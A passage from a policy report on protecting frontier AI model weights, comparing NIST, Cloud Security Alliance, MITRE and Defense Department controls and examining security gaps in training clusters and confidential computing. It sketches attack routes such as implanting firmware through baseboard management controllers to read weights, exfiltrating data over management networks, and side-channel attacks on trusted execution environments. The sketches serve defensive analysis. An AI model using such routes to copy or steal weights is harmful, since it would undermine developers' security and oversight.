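| Finished model | Scan for malware and backdoors | PW.7.2 |
| Release | Provide hashes or digital signatures for the model, and sign changes to it | PS.2.1 |
| Afterwards | Track the model, its derivatives, and the libraries and pipelines that produced it | PS.3.2 |

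These measures mainly address tampering, but several also protect against theft. Files in some model formats can run code when a program opens them. If a researcher downloads a malicious file of this kind and loads it on the training cluster, the attacker's code runs with the researcher's permissions, possibly close to the developer's own weights. Checking acquired models under PW.4.4 reduces this risk. Tracking derivatives also helps, because a fine-tuned or compressed version may be almost as valuable as the original, and a developer cannot protect versions it has lost track of.

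Provenance is harder to establish for weights than for ordinary software. A company can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and confirm that the result matches the released file. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that weights take their final form only through training and fine-tuning, and that developers cannot track every aspect of those stages. They recommend documenting whatever the secure practices do not cover. A valid signature on a checkpoint therefore proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not that the training run was uncompromised.

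Two tasks in the profile could also increase the number of copies of the weights. Under PS.3.1, the developer archives the files needed for each release, and RV.2.2 includes criteria for rolling back to an earlier version of a model. Both are good engineering, but each gives the developer a reason to keep old weights, and the profile sets no limit on how many.

### What the profile leaves to the developer

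The wording is deliberately general. The SSDF is meant to suit organisations of any size and sector, so it expects the extent and formality of each practice to vary with the producer's own "security assumptions". The profile takes the same approach. NIST has considered adding examples of how to carry out the AI-specific items, but the published profile has none.

RAND's benchmarks show how much this leaves open:

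| Question | SP 800-218A | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read weights directly? | No one, though "indirect" has no definition | At SL3, a suggested limit of 50 people, on an isolated network |
| Where can weights be? | In approved environments, if the developer treats weights as sensitive data | From SL2, on servers and never on laptops |
| How much can leave the system? | No figure | At SL4, an amount capped by hardware |
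| Who tests the defences? | The developer verifies its toolchains as often as the risk warrants | From SL3, an elite outside team with employee credentials |

The profile seems stricter than SL3 on direct access. A developer that removed all direct human access would go further than RAND requires at that level, although RAND also requires a vetted interface and many other measures.

The profile also does not specify an attacker. "Risk-proportionate" protection for weights could mean protection against an opportunistic employee or against an intelligence service. PW.8.1 mentions penetration testing and red teaming, but as tests of the model, so a developer could complete the task without having testers try to steal the weights.

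SP 800-218A has no certification scheme, so a contract is the closest thing to enforcement. Booth and colleagues suggest that a customer and a model developer can agree on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part. A large customer could use such an agreement to demand evidence on PS.1.3, but most customers worry about their own data and have little reason to use their bargaining power to protect the developer's weights. RAND's SL2 refers only to the general SSDF, so a developer could satisfy that item without reading the AI profile.

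### From the 2023 order to the 2025 draft

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, required NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST held a workshop in January 2024, published a first draft by Booth and colleagues on 29 April, and released the final version on 26 July.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction that produced SP 800-218A but did not withdraw the document, which NIST published under a 2014 law that gives it ongoing responsibility for federal information security guidelines. In April 2026 NIST still listed the profile as final on its project page. NIST also draws on the profile in its project for AI overlays to SP 800-53, called COSAiS until October 2026 and now COSIS. Little has changed for private developers, since following the profile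 was voluntary under the order too.

Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025, called for an update to the SSDF, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025, with comments open until 30 January 2026. The draft adds practices on continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable software updates (PS.4). Its list of changes includes nothing on AI models, and PS.1 in the draft still covers only code, so weight protection would remain in SP 800-218A.

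The draft and the profile do not fully match. The profile extends version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific advice on PO.6 or PS.4. It also uses the number PW.3 for its practice on training data, although the SSDF retired that number when it merged an older practice into PW.4. The draft still lists PW.3 under its old title, on third-party software. A developer that cites "PW.3" in a contract or an audit should therefore name the document too.

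Anyone can write a community profile, and NIST offers to list those that outside groups publish. As of its April 2026 update, NIST knew of none. Frontier developers could jointly write one that defines indirect access and sets alert thresholds for weights, without waiting for NIST to revise its own text.

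## Industry control matrices and crosswalks

The four standards share many requirements but word them differently, so a developer that uses several of them repeats a lot of work. Industry groups and government bodies have tried to reduce this repetition with control matrices, which gather requirements into one list, and crosswalks, which link the list to each standard. These tools save time, but mapping one document to another can leave out a requirement about weights.

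### Building a crosswalk

NIST sets out three steps for mapping one document to another:

1. Write down the use case: who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of item it links, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be.
2. Choose a style of relationship.
3. Compare the items in pairs and record how each pair is related, with reasons.

It recommends starting with a sample and asking other experts to review it, which reduces the effect of one person's bias.

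The style determines how much a reader can learn. A plain crosswalk records only that two items are related, while a style borrowed from set theory uses five relationships:

| Relationship of A to B | Example of A | Example of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Encrypt all stored weights | Store weights only in encrypted form |
| Subset | Encrypt checkpoints | Encrypt all stored data |
| Superset | Encrypt all stored data | Encrypt checkpoints |
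| Intersects | Encrypt checkpoints and back them up | Encrypt checkpoints and log every read |
| No relationship | Encrypt checkpoints | Screen new employees |

The mapper also states whether the comparison is based on the wording of each item, its meaning, or the result of carrying it out. This choice can change the answer. For example, two NIST frameworks have nearly identical requirements for managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. For weights, comparing results is usually most useful, because what matters is whether a thief would face the same obstacle.

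Another style records how one item helps to achieve another. The first item may be one possible way of achieving the second, a necessary part of it, or a prerequisite for it, as when a developer has to know where its checkpoints are before it can encrypt all of them. Software can convert most set relationships into this style, but an expert has to re-examine every "intersects" because the label does not show which parts overlap.

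NIST advises mappers to record the strongest direct relationships and leave out tenuous ones, so a missing link in a crosswalk is only weak evidence of a gap.

### Why matches do not chain

With a mapping from A to B and another from B to C, it is tempting to join them and conclude that A matches C. Suppose three standards each have one control:

- A: encrypt checkpoints and verify their hashes.
- B: verify the hashes of stored files and check firmware at start-up.
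- C: check firmware at start-up and seal server cases against tampering.

Suppose controls A and B both include hash checks, and controls B and C both include firmware checks, but A and C have nothing in common. Joining the two mappings through B would still link C to A, even though a developer that satisfies C may have left its checkpoints unencrypted and unverified.

Some joins are safe:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
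|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | The same relationship as B to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Intersects | They overlap at least in part |
| Subset | Intersects | Nothing |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

The mistake in the fifth row is the easiest to make with SP 800-53, because many of its controls are broad. For example, the control for stored data covers encrypting both checkpoints and customers' emails, but encrypting one does not protect the other.

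Even the safe joins assume that both mappers read B in the same way. With SP 800-53, the first mapper may have assumed that a control's blank would be filled with "model weights" and the second with "customer records", in which case they mapped two different requirements under the same control number. NIST similarly warns that, in its supportive style, A may support B in a different way than B supports C, so readers should check the use case behind each mapping.

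### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a list of controls for AI systems with mappings to several other frameworks. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). *AI Controls Matrix v1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) introduced the first version, which had 243. The matrix contains everything in the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so most of its domains cover familiar topics such as encryption, access management, logging, data centres and supply chains. The main structural addition is a domain on model security.

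The matrix comes with a 320-question questionnaire and guidelines for implementation and auditing. For STAR for AI Level 1, a company submits its own answers to the Alliance's public registry. Level 2 requires a third-party audit.

The matrix divides duties among five roles:

- Model providers train and distribute models.
- Cloud service providers supply the infrastructure.
- Orchestrated service providers connect models to other services.
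- Application providers build products on them.
- AI customers use the result.

A frontier developer that trains a model, sells a chatbot and owns its data centres has at least three of these roles and has to combine the guidance for all of them. A developer that rents its machines shares the work with a cloud provider. The matrix's spreadsheet lists who owns each control, which reduces the confusion over responsibility that NIST warns shared controls can cause.

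Advice written for a specific role can add little to the general advice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give shared advice for each control, followed by advice for model providers. For the control on independent assessments, the advice for model providers repeats the shared advice almost word for word.

### What the matrix requires for weights

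The model security domain has 13 controls:

| Controls | Subject |
|---|---|
| MDS-01 | Security of the training pipeline |
| MDS-02 | Scanning model files for vulnerabilities and attacks |
| MDS-03 to MDS-05 | Documentation of models |
| MDS-06 and MDS-07 | Analysing adversarial attacks and hardening models against them |
| MDS-08 and MDS-09 | Checking hashes of checkpoints; signing models |
| MDS-10 and MDS-11 | Monitoring performance; preparing for failures |
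| MDS-12 | Risks of open models |
| MDS-13 | Secure file formats |

Bregkou lists "Model weights protection" and unauthorised access among the threats and topics this domain addresses. But none of the 13 control statements limits who may read or copy the weights. MDS-01 comes closest, since a developer could include access rules in its measures for the training pipeline. Most of the others deal with tampering, misbehaviour or documentation.

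Protection against copying comes mainly from the ordinary domains, and it becomes specific only in the instructions for auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give auditors steps to follow for each control. Several concern weights:

- Under LOG-03, on security monitoring, auditors check that the provider can detect unauthorised access to models and model exfiltration.
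- Under LOG-07, they check that logs record access to model weights.
- Under LOG-12, they check that the logs of encryption keys would support an investigation into who accessed the weights.
- Under LOG-13, they check that physical access records cover places where the provider stores checkpoints.

The most valuable step may be one under A&A-02, the control on independent assessments, in which auditors confirm that the provider's audits cover training environments. This check would catch the omission of those environments, which ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP both allow.

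The steps are guidance, and auditors may adapt them. LOG-03 does not specify how much outgoing data should trigger an alert or how quickly someone must respond. The matrix's model security controls also have no equivalent of RAND's attacker tiers. Under MDS-06, auditors check that the provider has ranked possible attacks by feasibility, impact and likelihood. The provider therefore judges how likely a state attack is, as it does under ISO/IEC 27001.

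The auditing guidelines also contain mistakes. The steps for MDS-13 in the model provider edition describe the responsibilities of orchestrated service providers. The first step for SEF-02, which covers security incident handling, is to confirm that the application provider has the right policies. An auditor who followed these steps would examine the wrong company.

The Alliance is planning to add an annex on catastrophic AI risk to the matrix. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), the Alliance scheduled work on validation protocols for October to December 2026, pilot assessments for the first half of 2027 and public registry entries for the second half. The announced plan included no control text, so it is too early to know whether the annex will cover weight theft.

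### The matrix's mappings to other frameworks

Bregkou reports how many of the matrix's 247 controls each framework covers. "No gap" means the framework covers the control, and "full gap" means it has nothing comparable.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, the German cybersecurity agency's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | 145 | 97 | 5 |
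| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI companion, AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These counts show how much of the matrix each framework covers, not the reverse. The figure of 145 for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not mean that a company using the matrix has met 59% of that standard.

The ratings that accompany the counts also need careful reading. The Alliance rates its alignment with AIUC-1 as "High", although AIUC-1 has no counterpart for 104 of the controls. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of them, such as physical security, to ISO/IEC 27001 and similar schemes. That is a fair defence, but a developer that holds only the AIUC-1 certificate still lacks those 97 controls.

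Bregkou's list does not include SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports six mappings where Bregkou lists five, probably because one of the five combines two NIST documents. The web page for the matrix's first version claimed a mapping to ISO/IEC 27001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, a draft released for public comment, was "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002", and the final version may still rely on those two standards. This would explain why ISO/IEC 42001 has only five full gaps against a matrix that covers topics from cabling to key rotation.

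The two NIST documents in the table deal with AI risk and leave most infrastructure security to companion documents such as SP 800-53. The package therefore has no mapping to SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue most useful for protecting weights, and a developer has to make one or use someone else's.

### One control, mapped twice

MDS-08, on model integrity checks, is a good test case because it specifically covers checkpoints. It requires a provider to calculate and compare cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints to detect unauthorised changes. The provider must do this at least annually, depending on the risk, and whenever a checkpoint changes hands.

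The closest match in SP 800-53 is SI-7, the integrity control, which leaves the organisation to specify what it covers. Two enhancements, SI-7(1) on when to run the checks and SI-7(6) on cryptographic methods, make the match closer.

A crosswalk would show the same link between MDS-08 and SI-7 however an organisation fills in SI-7's blanks, but the actual overlap depends on what it writes there. If a developer writes "all checkpoints", selects both enhancements and schedules the checks to include every transfer, SI-7 covers everything MDS-08 requires. If it writes "operating systems and firmware", the two controls share no specific safeguard.

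ISO/IEC 27001 has a weaker match. The nearest control is probably 8.24, on rules for the use of cryptography, because hashing is a cryptographic technique. But a company can satisfy 8.24 with rules that cover only encryption, without ever hashing a checkpoint. The two controls therefore intersect in meaning at best.

| Detail in MDS-08 | In SI-7 and its enhancements | In ISO/IEC 27001, control 8.24 |
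|---|---|---|
| Applies to model checkpoints | Only if the organisation lists them | Lost |
| Uses cryptographic hashes | Kept if the organisation selects SI-7(6) | Only if the company's own rules require them |
| At least once a year | The organisation sets the timing | Lost |
| After any change of hands | Only if the organisation chooses this moment | Lost |

The mapping can also add a requirement that MDS-08 leaves out, since SI-7 requires the organisation to decide what it will do when it finds an unauthorised change. MDS-08's minimum of an annual check is weak for a training cluster, because a 60-day run could finish before the first check. MDS-09 partly makes up for this by requiring a provider to verify a model's signature each time it loads the model from storage.

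Like other integrity checks, these controls would not detect copying. LOG-03 is more relevant to theft, but its most important detail, model exfiltration, appears only in the auditing steps. The control statement requires monitoring and alerts for security events in general, so anyone who maps the statement alone to SP 800-53 will find a good match in SI-4, on system monitoring, and miss that detail.

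### Errors in a coverage analysis

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* is a public attempt at the missing mapping to SP 800-53. For each of the 243 controls in the earlier version, it lists the corresponding SP 800-53 controls, estimates how well they cover it, and describes what they leave out. Estimated coverage averages 74.4%, with 37 controls covered fully (85% or more), 161 substantially, 43 partially and 2 weakly.

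An average like this treats every control equally, so one on locking laptop screens counts as much as one on the training pipeline. Open Security Architecture describes the percentages as informed estimates that qualified assessors should check before anyone relies on them for compliance.

The notes on model security need more than a check. For 11 of the 13 controls, the description of the gap does not fit the control's title:

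| Control | Title in the matrix | Subject of the gap note |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-02 | Model Artifact Scanning | Inventory and registry of models |
| MDS-06 | Adversarial Attack Analysis | Signing models and detecting altered weights |
| MDS-07 | Model Hardening | Access to models, including restrictions on access to weights |
| MDS-08 | Model Integrity Checks | Resistance to adversarial inputs |
| MDS-09 | Model Signing/Ownership Verification | Privacy and extraction of training data |
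| MDS-13 | Secure Model Format | Scoring the risk of models |

The note for MDS-12, on open models, fits, and the one for MDS-01 is loosely related. The others seem to have been written for a different list of controls. A version change does not explain the mismatch, since the titles and numbers in this domain are the same in versions 1.0.3 and 1.1.

The error on MDS-07 matters most for protecting weights, because a reader who trusts the note would think the matrix has a dedicated control on access to weights. MDS-07 is about making models resist adversarial attacks.

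Some of the mapped controls are wrong as well. Open Security Architecture maps MDS-09, on signing models, to two SP 800-53 controls on personal information and one on engineering principles. The controls that would help a developer plan its signing process, on integrity and cryptography, appear under MDS-06 instead.

In other rows, the match is correct even though the note is wrong. The note for key rotation describes access to keys, for example, but both subjects fall under SC-12, the SP 800-53 control on key management. MDS-08 is correctly matched to SI-7, although its note is about adversarial inputs.

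Version 1.1 also renumbers some controls. LOG-12 covers physical access logs in version 1.0.3 but the logging of encryption keys in version 1.1, which moves physical access logs to LOG-13. A company that uses the old crosswalk with the new matrix will therefore link some controls to the wrong requirements, so it should match controls by title and text and cite the version.

Parts of the analysis are still useful. For instance, its notes on encryption are correct that SP 800-53 does not mention model parameters. But the mistakes are easy to find by comparing a dozen titles with their notes, and reviewing a sample, as NIST recommends, would probably have caught them.

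### SAFE-AI

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, instead added AI threats to the existing SP 800-53 process. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for people who secure systems, write security plans and assess controls, especially in federal agencies. It supplements three steps of the government's process: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. It includes interview questions and answers for assessors who know ordinary IT systems but not AI.

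SAFE-AI takes its threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is based on real incidents and demonstrations by security researchers. ATLAS classifies attacks by goal and technique, not by the attacker's resources. An assessor could use SAFE-AI to check whether a system addresses a particular technique, but would need RAND's tiers to judge whether the defence would hold against a state.

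SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. Each risk must be addressed in at least one element, and the same control can need different guidance for each. Weights do not clearly belong to any of the four, because Kressel and colleagues define the model as a program and its algorithms, and the data as what developers use for training and tuning. A careful assessor would treat weights as part of the model, but under these definitions each team could assume that another is responsible for them.

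Much of SAFE-AI is about organisations that obtain a model from someone else. They have little way of knowing what went into it, so the main worry is that the model is dangerous to its user, not that someone will steal it.

One of its rules does apply directly to weights. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the information with the right queries. A developer that fine-tunes a model on a customer's confidential records should therefore protect the new weights at least as strictly as the records. The rule does not require protecting a model trained only on public data, however capable.

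### The Defense Department's tailoring guide

The US Department of Defense has a guide to choosing controls for AI systems, written for system owners and the officials who authorise systems (DoD, 2025). It applies to the department's own AI systems and to those that contractors operate for it, so a frontier developer would encounter it as a contractor. Those responsible for each system decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible.

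The guide separates the model from the infrastructure that hosts it. The infrastructure needs a formal authorisation to operate, while the model goes through a lighter assessment whose results become part of the infrastructure's file. For each stage of a system's life, tables list threats, mostly from ATLAS, and SP 800-53 controls, with separate columns for infrastructure and models. Separate columns are more useful for protecting weights than a single list, because users have to consider the model's own controls.

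DoD lists foreign intelligence collection and reverse engineering among the risks it wants to manage, so it is clearly concerned about state attackers, but it does not grade attackers. Its closest equivalent to a higher tier is a recommendation that the intelligence community assess whether an AI system gives the military a technical advantage. If it does, stricter departmental rules on protecting critical technology apply. This test depends on the system's value, so it is closer to an impact level than to RAND's scale.

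The guide's instructions for retiring a system list weights among the items that staff must dispose of securely. For data stored in the cloud, disposal means destroying the encryption keys. This is practical for old checkpoints, since a developer that encrypted hundreds of copies under one key can make them all unreadable at once, provided no other copy of the key exists.

Elsewhere, protection for weights depends on the general controls. Some of DoD's choices are good ones that many developers would overlook:

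- SR-4, on provenance, is in none of NIST's baselines, but the guide lists it for models at the design stage.
- AU-13 has an organisation watch public sources for signs that its information has leaked. For a developer, this could mean searching file-sharing sites for its own model.
- SI-20, called tainting, involves planting data that reveals whether information has left the organisation. A developer might mark its weights so that it could recognise a stolen copy.

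The last two would help a developer discover a theft.

The guide is weaker on stopping the theft. It lists "Full Model Access", "Intellectual Property Theft" and "Exfiltration via Inference API" among the threats to deployed systems. The controls for that stage include boundary protection (SC-7) and blocking network traffic by default (SC-7(5)), but not exfiltration prevention (SC-7(10)). The tables also omit AC-3(2), on two-person approval, and SI-4(18), on covert exfiltration. They include two-person approval for system changes (CM-5(4)), but that would not cover copying a checkpoint. The tables list priorities and do not replace the baseline that each system must already meet, so a system may still have some of the missing controls. But a team that relied on the tables to identify what AI needs would not learn that it should limit the data leaving the system.

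## Training clusters and the limits of data-centre controls

The standards and the matrices that map them assume that a firewall, logging tool or administrator can monitor activity somewhere in a system. Training clusters lack several of these inspection points. Existing controls can compensate for some of the gaps, but closing the others requires hardware that chip makers do not yet sell.

### From storage to accelerator

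Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, divide an AI data centre into four zones:

- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The computing zone contains the servers and their accelerators.
- The access zone connects the site to its users and to outside data.
- The management zone is where administrators configure and monitor the rest.

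When a training run restarts after a failure, the storage zone sends the latest checkpoint to the servers in the computing zone. Each server has several accelerators and a host, the ordinary processors that run the operating system. The host typically loads its share of the checkpoint into its own memory, decrypts it and passes it to the accelerators, which keep it in fast memory packaged with the chip. At every training step the accelerators exchange gradients (the adjustments each has calculated for the weights) to keep their copies consistent. Links such as NVIDIA's NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks.

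### Traffic that no firewall sees

Most network security tools sit where traffic enters and leaves a data centre, but the great majority of traffic in a training cluster stays inside. If 10,000 accelerators each send 100 gigabits per second during an exchange, together they send a petabit per second, a thousand times what a firewall rated at one terabit per second can inspect. A five-terabyte model equals 0.04 seconds of this traffic, so a copy moving between servers is hard to notice by its size. The same copy should stand out at the edge of the cluster, where normal traffic is much smaller.

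Remote direct memory access (RDMA) removes another inspection point. On an ordinary network, the operating system handles incoming data, so security software on the server can examine it. With RDMA, one server's network card reads or writes another server's memory directly, without involving either operating system in each transfer. The operating system still sets up the connection and controls which areas of memory the card can access, so a developer can restrict and log that step. Security software on the server can inspect little of the data transferred after that.

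Operators of scientific supercomputers have had these problems for years, and NIST has written a security overlay for these systems, SP 800-234. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), says that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time" and suggests a private network that outsiders cannot reach. This helps against an attacker on the internet, but not against one who has taken over a server in the cluster or tapped a cable. For large flows in and out of the system, the draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed. That can reveal a theft, but only after some of the data has left.

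Adding network taps, which intercept traffic between servers or between accelerators and their users, could restore some of the missing visibility. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, considers taps as a way to verify international agreements about what AI chips may be used for, but the same taps could look for stolen weights. They would have to intercept all or almost all of the traffic to work. They also conflict with encryption, because a tap on an encrypted link can measure the amount of data and identify its destination but cannot read it.

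### Controllers below the operating system

Each server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. The BMC has its own network connection and works independently of the operating system. It can install firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and change how the server starts. Security software running in the operating system generally cannot detect what the BMC does.

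According to Guo and Tomlinson, researchers have found baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that leak credentials, have insecure remote interfaces, or let an attacker move from the controller to the server. An attacker who takes over a BMC could plant code in the server's start-up firmware, where it would survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks. When the next run starts, that code could read the weights from the host's memory as they pass to the accelerators. The restart needed to plant the code might not look suspicious, since hardware in clusters of this size fails every day, sometimes every hour.

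The stolen data could then leave by the same route. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, distinguishes theft through the main network from theft through the management network. A cap on outgoing data has to cover both networks.

Existing controls can reduce this risk considerably. Under the draft supercomputer overlay, only system administrators can enter the management zone, and they must use an approved path, such as a gateway, separate from the one ordinary users take. The overlay also gives this zone the most detailed logs. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", a label for systems that control everything else, and vetting the companies that supply its firmware. These measures require no new hardware,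 but if an attacker gets past them, the host's memory is exposed, and the only remedy is an accelerator whose security does not depend on its host.

### The Foundation for American Innovation's six gaps

The foundation's February 2026 review covered widely used standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices, and SOC 2, an audit scheme for service providers. It found that they were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls remain essential. The review considered only sites with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models, so it did not address the problems of running models for customers or sharing a data centre with other tenants.

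The table lists the six gaps it found. The last column assesses whether SP 800-53's controls can close them.

| Gap | What is different about a training cluster | Adapt a control or build new hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | Most traffic stays inside, beyond the reach of perimeter tools | Boundary controls (SC-7) work at the cluster's edge; inspecting or encrypting all internal traffic needs new hardware |
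| Management plane | One compromise can spread to many machines | Adapt access, logging and network controls; limiting the damage after a takeover needs new accelerators |
| Hardware, firmware and suppliers | Every card and switch has firmware, and few companies make them | Supplier reviews (SR-6) and start-up checks (SI-7(9)) help, but only if vendors cooperate |
| Checkpoints | Each one is a portable copy of the model | Adapt encryption, access and location controls by filling in their blanks |
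| Detection and response | Monitoring tools cannot keep up, and stopping a run wastes expensive computing time | Adapt response plans; monitoring at full speed needs new hardware |
| Physical security and emanations | States may attack the building or pick up signals from the equipment | Adapt the government's rules for classified sites; protecting the chip itself needs new hardware |

Detection and response is the easiest gap to narrow through planning. Suppose a monitoring tool flags odd behaviour on one server at 3 a.m. Disconnecting the server could halt a run that has already taken weeks, so the engineer on duty will be tempted to wait until morning. By then, a thief could have a complete copy of the weights. The foundation recommends a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, such as weight theft, corrupted checkpoints and manipulated training data, with a response plan for each. A good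 plan would specify when to stop a run and who can order it.

### What NIST has drafted

NIST published SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on it with the laboratory that writes the agency's security guidelines. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as a threat and gap analysis that later guidelines will build on.

Many of the threats Guo and Tomlinson list are relevant to model weights. When customers share accelerators, for instance, the next user may find data that the previous job left in memory. Training across several sites exposes traffic on the links between them. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because agents can act autonomously inside the system.

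Their proposed measures are general:

- Log users' queries and the model's responses, and watch for attempts to copy the model through its answers.
- Monitor who uses data and models, and keep a history of versions.
- Apply zero trust, with continuous checks on every user, device and program.
- Use hardware that verifies firmware before running it, and confidential computing.
- Require human approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service.
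- Build security and verification into the data centre from the start.

An attacker who compromises a single component can sometimes steal the model despite zero trust, contrary to what Guo and Tomlinson write. If that component is the service that loads checkpoints, the attacker has permission to read the weights and will pass the continuous checks.

The draft covers only the computing environment. It excludes site perimeters, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff, which NIST plans to address in a related project. The draft describes insiders and tampered hardware as serious threats, but its scope leaves much of the defence against them to other documents.

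Guo and Tomlinson intend to build the later guidelines on the supercomputer overlay. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May 2026. It starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls. Starting there saves work, because the overlay's authors, many of them from national laboratories, have already settled how to apply SP 800-53 to very fast machines. They wrote it for a different kind of user, though, and several choices in the 2025 draft would be risky for frontier weights:

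- Logging gets the lowest priority in the computing and data storage zones, which are the two zones that hold weights.
- Operators may skip a list of approved software, because scientists need to run their own programs.
- Regular integrity checks of a whole file system are considered infeasible.
- Backups can leave out much of the data because intermediate results "have little innate value".

In a frontier training run, however, the intermediate results include the checkpoints. Guidelines for AI data centres would need to reverse these choices for weights and ideally start from the high baseline, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommends.

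Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. IAPS also found no such standard and recommends developing one in phases, from current best practice up to protection against attacks by states. Governments could then refer to it in purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors and insurers how secure they are. IAPS thinks that without a standard, companies will spend too little on security, because they would not bear all the harm a breach does to society.

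According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the European ETSI framework covers confidential computing, isolation between users of the same accelerators, recovery of interrupted training runs, and tamper-resistant logs. These mechanisms address several of the same gaps, so a developer can begin without waiting for NIST.

### Keeping weights encrypted in use

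Encrypting a disk protects a checkpoint only until a server loads it. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that the hardware has to decrypt the weights fully to run a model, because techniques for computing on encrypted data are still too slow at this scale. Confidential computing reduces the exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, which the chip isolates from the operating system and the machine's administrators.

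The developer also needs evidence that the protected area is genuine and runs the expected code. Supplying it is called remote attestation. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft, describe how to combine it with key management:

1. The developer encrypts the model and keeps the key in a separate system.
2. A program starts inside the protected environment. The chip measures the firmware, operating system and application code, and signs the results with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
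3. A verification service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.
4. If they match the developer's policy, a key service releases the decryption key in a form that only the protected environment can open.
5. The program decrypts the model inside the protected environment and runs it.

An administrator who copies the encrypted file or starts a modified version of the program does not get the key. This fixes a weakness in the checkpoint store described earlier, where someone who took over the loading service could read everything.

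Attestation proves which code is running, but the approved code may still be unsafe. If a reviewer approves a change that makes the training program leak the weights, the measurements will still match and the key service will release the key, so code review matters as much as the hardware.

The NIST example is also much simpler than a cluster. Bartock and colleagues ran an encrypted model on sample health data in a virtual machine protected by features built into Intel's processors. The example shows how to release keys safely, but not how to protect weights spread across thousands of accelerators. They limit their claims to "normal operation" on a patched and attested platform.

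Researchers have found ways around these protections. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, studies the same Intel technology and notes that most deployments exclude microarchitectural side channels, which are leaks through a processor's shared internal parts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* cites two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, as evidence that flawed implementations are vulnerable through side channels or the data connections between chips.

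Confidential computing is newer on accelerators. NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper generation of GPUs, and according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), customers can use it without changing their AI applications. However, the design is proprietary, which makes it hard for outside researchers to examine. IAPS says proprietary designs also make it hard to study side channels in AI hardware, which it thinks is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks.

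Support for confidential computing also varies between chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack market review written by elsiejang1 some time after November 2025, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet have it. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, so a thief could target whichever offers the least protection.

### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

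Thiergart and colleagues set the most demanding requirements. They want accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or has physical possession of the chip.

| Requirement | SP 800-53 control | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator decides who can read its memory, and the host cannot override it | SC-49 | Take over the host and read the weights from the accelerator |
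| Accelerators encrypt the data they send to each other | SC-8(1) | Copy data from the links between chips |
| A dedicated part of the chip stores keys that the host cannot reach | SC-28(3) | Steal the key and decrypt the weights elsewhere |
| Accelerators prove their identity and firmware to each other and to outsiders | IA-3, SI-7(9) | Substitute a tampered accelerator and have it receive weights |
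| Accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer | SI-7(10) | Replace the firmware and switch off the other protections |
| Accelerators run only signed code, in ways that cannot leak data | SI-7(15) | Make the chip export the weights |
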